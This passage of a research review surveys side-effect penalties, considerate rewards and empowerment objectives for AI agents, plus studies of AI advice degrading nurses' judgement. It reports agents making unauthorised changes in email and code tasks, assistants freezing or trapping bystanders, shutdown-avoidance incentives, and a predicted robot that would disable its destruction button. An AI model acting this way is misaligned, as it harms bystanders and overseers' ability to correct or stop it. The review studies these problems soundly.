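where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Gains count as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could escape shutdown and owe nothing, since staying on only increases what it can do. The extra rewards can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in the small grids. An action that closes off many random goals probably closes off the one the designer forgot to mention.

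Both measures are based on what the agent itself could still do and don't represent what other people want. A later method, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), is also based on what the agent could still do, since it rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of the future-task method and attainable utility preservation.

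The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* tests whether this matters. In a shared kitchen, the researchers compared their agent with one that had no extra reward and one that used the future-task method, which plans as if the next cook had the same abilities as the agent. The table lists the extra steps for the agent, then for the next cook.

| Scenario | No extra reward | Next cook assumed to be like the agent | Next cook's own abilities |
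|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, the agent only has to close the fridge, which any cook would want. In the peanut scenario, the next cook has an allergy, but the agent that plans for a cook like itself wipes the kitchen clean without disinfecting it. In the salt scenario, the same agent is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to get it. In the last scenario, both agents turn on the oven before they leave, which saves the next cook two steps.

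The researchers designed the peanut and salt scenarios to expose this weakness, so the table does not show how common it is. The comparison also leaves out relative reachability, attainable utility preservation, and the future-task method's baseline.

### What the agent has to know

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent the next worker's exact value function. They suggest that a designer could estimate it by watching the environment, running simulations or asking many people, but did not test any of these methods.

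The remedy can fail if the estimate is wrong. Suppose disinfecting the kitchen takes one step more than wiping it, and a cook with an allergy loses 100 points if nobody disinfects it. If the agent thinks the next cook has the allergy with probability *p*, the extra step saves 100*p* points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 1%. An agent whose list contains no cook with an allergy will never take it. The worst-case version does not help, because it covers only the value functions on the list.

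*Be Considerate* also describes a version that needs less information. It rewards the agent according to the share of later workers who could start their task. In a building with three places for a mail-room key, the agent with *α*<sub>2</sub> = 1 used the nearest room, which two of five workers could enter. With *α*<sub>2</sub> = 5 it used a room that four could enter, which still locked one worker out. With *α*<sub>2</sub> = 25 it walked to the common area, which all five could use.

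The other workers in these simulations follow fixed policies. The researchers argue that an agent cannot make people cooperate, so it should treat their habits as part of its surroundings. But people's habits change in response to the agent. If a kitchen robot preheats the oven every evening, the cooks may stop checking it and put dough into a cold oven the first time the robot fails to preheat it.

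People also act on what they believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers how an agent's actions change what others know or believe, and shows that an existing method can be extended to avoid some of these effects in certain cases. In a real workshop, moving the key to a more convenient place could delay the next worker if nobody told them where it was.

### Why a considerate agent might never finish

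The next worker's value is usually negative, and the agent receives it only when it finishes. If waiting isn't penalized, an agent can avoid this negative value by never finishing.

*Be Considerate* gives conditions that rule this out for the average version. There must be no discounting, the agent's own reward must be negative at every step, and some policy must be certain to finish from any state. Every optimal policy then finishes with probability 1, because a policy with any chance of going on forever has an expected total of minus infinity, whereas one that is certain to finish has a finite total.

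Discounting breaks this argument. With *γ* = 0.9, both weights at 1 and one point lost per step, an agent that goes on forever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Suppose the next worker's value will be −*L* however the agent finishes. An agent that finishes after *n* steps loses

10(1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) + 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>*L*,

which is less than 10 only if *L* is less than 10. An estimated loss of 20 points for the next worker would be enough to keep the agent in the workshop forever. The experiments in *Be Considerate* used no discounting, but a designer who does use it cannot rely on this guarantee.

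Attainable utility preservation has a similar problem. In the grids that Turner and colleagues used, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode. The agent could then no longer pursue any of its extra rewards, so the fraction in the penalty equalled 1 and the final reward was 1 − *λ*. With *λ* above 1, the agent never went to the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method but adjusts the strength of the penalty during use instead of fixing it in advance.

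### Whose costs count, and how much

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also allows a separate weight for each person. In one grid, three agents lose a point for every step to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. The garden belongs to one of them, Alice, who loses 20 points when somebody walks through it. When Alice's weight is 0, the acting agent crosses the garden, and when it is 1, the agent walks around. When it is 10, the agent loses 50 points to build a fence, and Bob, the third agent, has to take the longer path too.

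If Bob would otherwise have crossed once, the fence saves Alice 20 points, which the weight raises to 200. In unweighted terms, the agent gives up 50 points and uses some of Bob's time to save Alice 20. The result also depends on whether Alice's 20 points and Bob's steps are comparable. The researchers acknowledge that agents may have rewards on very different scales and that suitable weights may be hard to find. They also warn that somebody could deliberately set the weights to make an agent harm others.

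The 2024 paper presents the method as a way to make AI agents respect people with different values. Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen that cleans up, leaves some milk for others and takes care over allergies. Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to whoever is worst off, or combining group members' values by a vote. They report no new experiments, so it is unclear how these rules would change an agent's behaviour. Researchers could avoid modelling people's goals by measuring empowerment, which is how much a person's actions determine future states, but *Be Considerate* cautions that such a measure may respond to things nobody wants to control.

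### Breaking a vat to save a person

A penalty for side effects can make an agent less helpful to people. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. For its own task, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 points per step. They added a penalty for side effects and a reward for improving another agent's situation, which the agent judged by imagining itself in the other's place.

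The table shows results for two simple layouts with a vat on the shortest route. In one the vat was empty, and in the other it held a person.

| Agent's reward | Empty vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Task and reward for helping | 0.7% | 100% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The agent with only the task reward rescued people by accident, because it smashed whatever was in its way. With the penalty added, the agent protected the vats but left the person inside. Only the agent with all three parts distinguished vats with people inside from those without. But in a harder layout without people, an agent trained the same way left only about two-thirds of the vats intact.

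The agent could learn that being in a vat is bad because it could get trapped in one itself during training. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) had already estimated another agent's value by projecting the learning agent's own rewards onto it. This works for dangers that both agents share, but it would miss a danger that only the other agent faces, such as a peanut allergy.

### Side effects of language-model agents

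Language-model agents now work in email accounts and code repositories that other people also use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage committed a violation if it also commented on the linked internal ticket.

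The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure may mislead because it includes ambiguous requests, where the goal automatically counted as met and any change before asking a question was a violation. Among clear requests that the agents completed, the rate was 4.1%. Task success was a poor guide to which model was safest. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The test does not measure how much harm these changes did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some idea of the harm. Of its 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving agents and files, 42% described harm outside the project the agent was working on.

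The closest counterpart to the missing key is a code change that leaves something broken for the next programmer. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of real Python projects. They ran each later task twice with the same agent, starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The agent's success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own changes. The gap was 14 points when all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

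Most of this drop in performance came from faults the agent had left behind. When the agent started from its own code, that code failed earlier tests two-thirds of the time, and the agent finished only 1.9% of those tasks with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, the agent did about as well as when it started from the developers' code. Passing the old tests may therefore protect the next worker well, at least over three short tasks. But the next worker here was the same agent, so the study does not show whether people would find the code harder to maintain.

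Over longer sequences, the code itself may become a problem. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and complexity became more concentrated in 77% of the sequences. Explicit instructions about quality improved the first versions by up to a third on measures of complexity and redundant code, but the programs then deteriorated at the same rate as without them.

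## Disempower-Grid: help for one person takes control from another

A considerate reward protects other people only if the agent knows something about what they want. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure harm to others without modelling their goals. In their simulated grids, an AI assistant learns to help a user while another person, the bystander, acts in the same space. In 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on its abilities and reward, the assistant left the bystander with less control over what happened next.

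Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) posted the first version in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The team has since changed the title, added a theorem and tested many more layouts.

### Three agents on a small grid

Disempower-Grid, the researchers' test suite, places a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal, earn one point for reaching it, and then get a new goal in another open cell. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so the user can do well without the bystander doing badly.

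People cannot walk through boxes. An assistant with a body can push or pull the boxes next to it, but it takes up a cell, so it can block people. An assistant without a body can move any box on the grid. The researchers can also let the assistant freeze the bystander for a few timesteps.

Only the assistant learns. The user and the bystander follow a standard path-planning algorithm, while the assistant trains with PPO for 1.25 million timesteps in games of 50 steps. Its reward takes one of two forms:

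- Under "goal inference", the assistant earns reward when it helps the user reach the goal. The name is misleading, because the program tells the assistant what the user's goal is.
- Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant earns reward for increasing the user's control over later states, and it sees nobody's goal.

The second objective comes from earlier work on helping people whose goals are hard to infer. *AvE* (2020) tested a version of this objective with real users, but the method could not outperform one that already knew the person's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant, which programmers in a user study preferred to a baseline. In both papers, the assistant helped one person and had no bystanders to consider.

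### Measuring control in bits

Yang and colleagues measure empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, meaning how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state that follows. For an action *A* and a later state *S*′, the formula is

*I*(*A*; *S*′) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′ | *a*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*s*′ | *a*) / *p*(*s*′)].

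Here *p*(*a*) is the chance that the person takes action *a*, *p*(*s*′ | *a*) is the chance that state *s*′ follows that action, and *p*(*s*′) is the chance of *s*′ averaged over all the actions.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, if nothing is random, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes they can bring about. Suppose a locked door separates two rooms of four cells each. Without the key, a person can reach four cells, so their empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. With the key, they can reach all eight, which raises it to 3 bits even if they never open the door.

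Empowerment can also fall while every place stays accessible. Suppose a person chooses between the left room and the right room with equal probability:

| What happens after the choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| The person always ends up in the chosen room | 1 bit |
| The person ends up in the chosen room 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| An assistant tosses a coin and picks the room | 0 bits |

In the last case, the person still ends up in each room half the time, but their choice has no effect. Yang and colleagues argue that measures of reachability could miss this loss of control.

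Researchers use the word "empowerment" for two quantities. *Empowerment* (2013), a standard introduction, defines it as the most information that a person's actions could carry about later states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment, and uses "effective empowerment" for the information carried by a particular way of acting. A hiker who stays on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many routes remain open. Effective empowerment is high if the hiker actually takes different routes down. Disempower-Grid uses effective empowerment.

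To decide whether an assistant has harmed the bystander, Yang and colleagues compare it with a reference assistant in the same grid with the same people. Let *J*<sub>B</sub>(*π*) be the bystander's empowerment added up over a game in which the assistant follows policy *π*, with later steps counting slightly less. The disempowerment caused by a learned policy *π*<sub>A</sub> is

*D*<sub>B</sub> = *J*<sub>B</sub>(*π*<sub>ref</sub>) − *J*<sub>B</sub>(*π*<sub>A</sub>),

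and the assistant disempowers the bystander if this is above zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant chooses its actions at random. Suppose the bystander has 2 bits at each of ten steps with the random assistant, for a total of 20. If the learned assistant blocks a corridor after four steps and leaves the bystander with 1 bit, the total is 14 and the disempowerment is 6, ignoring the discount.

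### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

Yang and colleagues define a local tradeoff as an action by the assistant that gives the user more expected empowerment, and the bystander less, than the reference assistant would. Their theorem applies to an assistant that takes such actions more often than the reference does. Let *η* be the total excess over the game, *δ*<sub>B</sub> the least empowerment the bystander loses from each such action, and *ε* the most the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. If *ηδ*<sub>B</sub> > *ε*, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference.

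For example, if the assistant takes four extra tradeoff actions and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each, the total loss from those actions is at least 2 bits. If the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits from the assistant's other actions, the net loss is at least half a bit.

This is close to saying that a person loses when their losses exceed their gains. The definition of a tradeoff includes the user's benefit, but the inequality doesn't depend on it, so the argument would apply equally to an assistant that blocked the bystander for no reason. Only the experiments address the difficult question of whether training an assistant to help the user leads it to choose such actions.

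### The highest and lowest rates came with the same ability

Yang and colleagues used 400 generated layouts to compare assistants with four sets of abilities, each under both objectives. Of the eight resulting rates, the highest and the lowest both belong to assistants that could freeze the bystander. Under goal inference, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts. Under empowerment maximisation, it did so in 27%. The other six combinations fell within this range. (The caption of the results table refers to the user's disempowerment, but the text makes clear that the rates are for the bystander.)

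A more capable assistant therefore did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the right objective may let a capable assistant help the user with less harm to others. This is a hypothesis, since the rates show that the objective mattered but not why. One possible reason is that a goal-driven assistant has little left to do once the user's path is clear, so it loses nothing by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximises empowerment can keep earning reward by moving other boxes out of the user's way.

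The low rate may also be partly due to the random reference, since an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander too. If freezing were one of ten possible actions and lasted four timesteps, a random assistant would keep the bystander frozen about a third of the time. A learned assistant that froze the bystander somewhat less often could look harmless or even helpful by comparison. This cannot explain the gap between the two objectives, because they share the same reference. But it could make both rates lower than they would be if the reference were an assistant that did nothing.

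In a hand-designed layout from the first version of the work, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander more often as it trained. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show that maximising empowerment discourages freezing.

The rates also depend on how the program builds its layouts. It starts the user in a cramped spot and places boxes around them, so the user needs help from the first step. It places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and discards any layout in which the bystander cannot reach their goal, which leaves the bystander with some control to lose. These conditions are good for finding the problem, but they make the rates weak evidence of how often it would occur in an ordinary room.

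### Four ways the bystander loses control

Yang and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the games:

- The assistant stands on the goal and keeps the bystander away from it.
- It builds a bottleneck by moving a box into a narrow passage.
- It leaves the bystander trapped while it attends to the user.
- It freezes the bystander.

The first version of the work shows how a bottleneck can form. The assistant, the user and a box begin near a hallway that the bystander needs. The assistant pushes the box to the right, which frees the user but shuts the bystander in the hallway, and it never pulls the box back. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving aside and leaving the box alone. It has no reason to prefer that option, because the bystander's position does not affect its reward.

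An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them gave the user less help in its own test layout but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. Restricting what an agent can do may therefore reduce its usefulness more than its harm. The restriction also made some mistakes permanent, because the assistant could not pull a badly placed box out of a corner.

Leaving someone trapped differs from the other three because the assistant may only be failing to help. A random assistant will occasionally free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that ignores the bystander counts as disempowering by comparison, even if the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant. Whether that is a harm depends on what the bystander was entitled to expect. A nurse's robot that passes a patient stuck behind a trolley has arguably done something wrong if it put the trolley there, and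 perhaps also if it could easily have moved the trolley, but the formula treats both cases alike.

### Rewarding the assistant for both people's control

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward, so that it maximises *J*<sub>U</sub> + *J*<sub>B</sub>, where *J*<sub>U</sub> is the user's total empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective in 110 layouts that differed only in the positions of a key and a goal. An agent had to pick up the key before it could score at the goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not block the passage with the box.

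With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 affected layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. The bystander also earned significantly more points, but the user earned significantly fewer than with an assistant that served only the user.

The improvement for the bystander was small where it occurred. In an appendix to the first version, the bystander is 2.08% above the level with a random assistant in those layouts and 0.59% below it in the rest, though the latter difference was not significant. The same appendix counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, so the share with a rise would be 48%, not the 52% in the main text, which may have swapped the two percentages. Either way, the joint objective removed most of the harm in about half the layouts and slightly benefited the bystander in the rest. All the layouts are variations on one floor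 plan, so the result may not carry over to others.

The joint objective rewards the assistant for increasing the bystander's empowerment as well as for avoiding harm. An extra bit for the bystander is rewarded as much as an extra bit for the user, so the assistant has a reason to leave the user waiting while it improves the bystander's position. The user can therefore lose out even if, as in the hallway, the assistant could have helped just as much without blocking anybody. Penalising only the bystander's losses, as the losses-only reward in Craft-World does, might reduce the user's loss. So might giving the bystander's empowerment less weight than the user's.

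In an earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) were more optimistic. They said that their extensions let an assistant empower one person without harming another. In one layout, the joint objective left both people with more empowerment and more points than a random assistant did. A user who expected the assistant's full attention would probably not use a random assistant as the baseline.

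The joint objective also becomes harder to use as more people enter the space, because the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take. Yang and colleagues call this requirement potentially unrealistic.

### What the simulated bystander cannot do

A person shut in a hallway would probably shout, ask the user to stop the assistant, or push the box. The simulated bystander does none of these things and never learns to avoid the assistant. Yang and colleagues kept its behaviour fixed to show that disempowerment can arise in a simple case, and they acknowledge that real people may adapt. Adaptation could reduce the harm, but it could also hide it. For example, a colleague who finds the meeting rooms booked every morning may stop trying to hold meetings, so the calendar will show no conflict.

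The small grid probably makes the harm more common. A single box can close the only route across 25 cells, while a larger building usually has another corridor. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. Real workplaces also have bottlenecks, which needn't be physical. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce rooms and popular times, but they have tested only grids.

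The program's estimate of empowerment leaves out part of the assistant's behaviour. The formal definition lets every agent follow its own policy, but if a person always takes the same action in a given state, the mutual information is zero however free the person is. To avoid this, the program tries each of the person's possible first actions in turn while everyone else moves at random. After that step everyone, including the assistant, moves at random until the end of the horizon. The estimate therefore reflects a box that the assistant has already put in the hallway, but not whether the assistant would open or close a door whenever the bystander approached.

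The drop in a person's empowerment can also be a poor guide to how much they have lost. If a bystander can reach eight cells and the assistant stands on one of them, the bystander's empowerment falls only from 3 bits to about 2.8. But if that cell is the goal, the bystander gets no reward until the assistant moves. The measure treats all eight cells alike because it doesn't depend on what the bystander wants, which is also why it can be used without knowing anyone's goals.

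The same limitation affects the user. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising a person's empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees a minimum average reward across the goals the person might have. Ji and colleagues prove a related guarantee for settings with a limited number of states, if the possible rewards are spread evenly in all directions. They also show that the guarantee fails when the rewards are uneven, and that in continuous settings a state can offer unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to adapt to a new task. People's goals are rarely spread evenly. Somebody in a kitchen is far more likely to want to reach the kettle than a particular floor tile, so an assistant that makes much more of the floor reachable may help them very little.

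### Whose control should count

Some losses of control are desirable. A lock on a medicine cabinet reduces the empowerment of anyone without a key, and a hospital robot that keeps visitors out of an operating theatre reduces theirs. An assistant that never reduced a bystander's control could do neither job. Measuring disempowerment can show that a bystander has lost control, but someone still has to judge whether the bystander should have had that control.

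Even if both people's control deserves protection, adding it up is only one way to balance their interests. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power. They reject mutual information as the measure of each person's power, because it does not say whether the person can attain goals and does not allow for human mistakes. They instead count the goals that a person could attain, giving more weight to those the person could attain reliably. If *I*<sub>h</sub> is the power of person *h* in bits, the total for the group is

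*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−*ξI*<sub>h</sub></sup>,

where a larger *ξ* gives stronger protection to whoever has least. This constructed example compares *P* at *ξ* = 1 with a plain sum:

| User's power | Bystander's power | Sum | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
| 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 | 0.42 |

The sum ranks the last two rows equally, above the first. Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks the second row last because the bystander has no choice left. At this value of *ξ*, no increase in the user's power could make up for taking the bystander's last bit. Heitzig and Potham accept that this protection may seem extreme and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right. The protection could be impractical in a crowded space, where an assistant might have to hold back because of one person whose only remaining option was to stand in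 the doorway.

Heitzig and Potham have worked out the consequences of their approach only for simplified situations, and they call for independent attempts to break it. There is also reason for caution because they predict that a robot following their objective would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose the power its help gave them.

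## Two studies of how an AI teammate changes people's judgement and talk

An AI system can affect what people conclude and how they talk to one another without moving anything in the room. The simulated bystander in Disempower-Grid can end up shut in a hallway, but it has no opinions to change. In a study of nurses and nursing students, misleading AI predictions about patients made participants' judgements much worse, even on cases they handled easily without help. In a second study, made up of two conversation experiments, people adopted some of an assistant's wording and turned to the subjects it mentioned. The assistants in these studies displayed predictions, drafted text or played recorded clues, so they had less freedom to act than the AI teammates in the earlier cases.

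### Nurses with an AI prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published the nurse study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Woods had also worked on the research into pilots and automation surprises. They tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates, and the researchers built the software themselves to resemble tools that hospitals already use.

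Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. The researchers varied what the AI added:

- nothing
- a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

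A good rating was high for an emergency patient and low for any other. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the annotations.

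Each percentage is the change in concern as a share of the gap in concern between the two kinds of patient. Suppose that people without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would raise concern for an emergency patient to 8.8, and a 100% deterioration would lower it to 4, the average for other patients.

### Why separate tests miss the effect

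The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. But when those cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Anyone who tested the nurses and the AI separately would miss this effect, because it occurs only when people see the predictions. They would conclude that the two had complementary strengths and expect the nurse to catch the AI's mistakes.

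A little algebra shows which numbers are missing. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let *k* be the chance that the person's final answer is right when the AI is right, and *c* the chance that it is right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the pair is

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *k*). In other words, the person has to correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Separate tests measure *a* and the accuracy of an unaided person, but neither *k* nor *c*.

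If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person keeps 95% of its right answers, the person must correct more than 45% of its mistakes for the two together to do better than the AI alone. People often fall short of this. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a decision task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In every 100 cases, people wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they corrected it.

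### Reliance that does not follow accuracy

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output more often than its accuracy justifies. In the nurse study, participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, so they could not rely on the AI selectively. In the Hanabi experiment, by contrast, people complained when a partner's moves made no sense to them.

In their AI Frontiers article, Morey and his colleagues say they think the AI's predictions changed how participants assessed the patients. They deny that participants made too little effort or consciously left the decision to the AI. The ratings alone cannot show whether they are right, because a nurse who interprets the whole chart in light of the red bar and a nurse who stops reading after seeing it could both give an emergency patient a 4.

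Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
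|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each drop is measured from performance with a correct suggestion, so part of it may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The nurse study provides little evidence about experience, since only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses.

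Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. This fits the weak effect of the annotations in the nurse study.

### Good help and the average patient

A hospital might accept some misleading predictions if the tool helps with most patients, and the nurse study offers some support for this. For a rough calculation, suppose every prediction either improves a rating by 60% or worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If one prediction in ten is misleading, ratings still improve by 43% on average. They stop improving on average when about 36% of predictions are misleading.

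However, raising the concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8 may not change what a nurse does, since 7 may already be enough to send for a doctor. Lowering it from 7 to 4 could mean that no doctor comes. The average gives equal weight to every point on the scale, but a point matters to the patient only if it changes their care.

Strong evidence also shows that a prediction tool can help on real wards. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients. The tool, CONCERN, uses patterns in nurses' records to detect deterioration, and it did so nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. It reduced the risk of death by over 35%. This is better evidence about patients' outcomes than ratings of historical cases. But an overall death rate can't show how nurses responded when the tool was wrong, and some patients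 could have been harmed despite the large average benefit.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, covering tasks outside hospitals as well. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

| People working with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
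| People alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of 0.53 puts the average person with AI above about 70% of people without it. AI help therefore improves average performance compared with a person working alone. But when researchers also tested the AI alone, the combination usually did worse than the better of the two. In 2024, the same researchers found this pattern in an earlier analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, with a *g* of 0.64 compared with the person alone and −0.23 compared with the better of the two.

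The second comparison is somewhat harsh because the better performer is identified after the scores are known, so its score may be inflated by luck. An organisation has to choose in advance. The comparison also rests on only 54 experiments, and when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. AI agents did most of the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

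Two trials with physicians fit the general pattern but add little certainty. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between physicians with AI and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 3.44, so adding physicians to the AI could have made the results much better or worse.

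People may find it harder to improve on better models. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person who overrules 2% of its right answers will lower the overall accuracy, even if they catch every mistake. The results of *AutoAnalysis* may not carry over to the newest models, since it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. But the algebra gives no reason to expect a more accurate AI to solve the problem of deciding when to overrule it.

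Dividing the work differently might help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which would spare the person from judging every answer. They treat this as a hypothesis because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Whether people can learn when to rely on AI

Most experiments give people little chance to find out when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session with 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten studies included any condition with such feedback.

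When people received both explanations and feedback, human-machine teams tended to do better than either the person or the machine alone (*g* = 0.30). Teams did worse when people received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). This is plausible because people need to see outcomes to learn whether an explanation's reasons can be trusted. The evidence is tentative, because the interval for the positive result runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and none of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback.

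Feedback is also harder to interpret on a ward than in an experiment. If a nurse acts on a warning and the patient stays stable, the warning may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Over months of practice, nurses could learn when to ignore the tool, or they could just get used to it. The nurse study gave each person ten cases, so it cannot show which is more likely. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise say their estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention.

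### An assistant's words in a later conversation

An AI system can also affect a team through the words it uses. People who talk together tend to settle on the same names for things, which saves effort and helps them keep track of what they are discussing. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked whether people use an assistant's words when talking to each other, even after the assistant has gone.

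In the first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT-4o to write replies to five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to suggest either warm, empathic replies or formal ones. Each participant then talked for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used. Among other questions, the interviewer asked what approach a customer service team should agree on.

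People who work on the same complaints will use many of the same words. The researchers therefore counted how many words each utterance shared with the speaker's own chat and how many it shared with the chat of a random person from the other group. The wording differed between the two versions. For example, 35 people saw "sorry" in the empathic version and only three in the formal one. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chat and 2.79 with the other person's (*p* = .0185).

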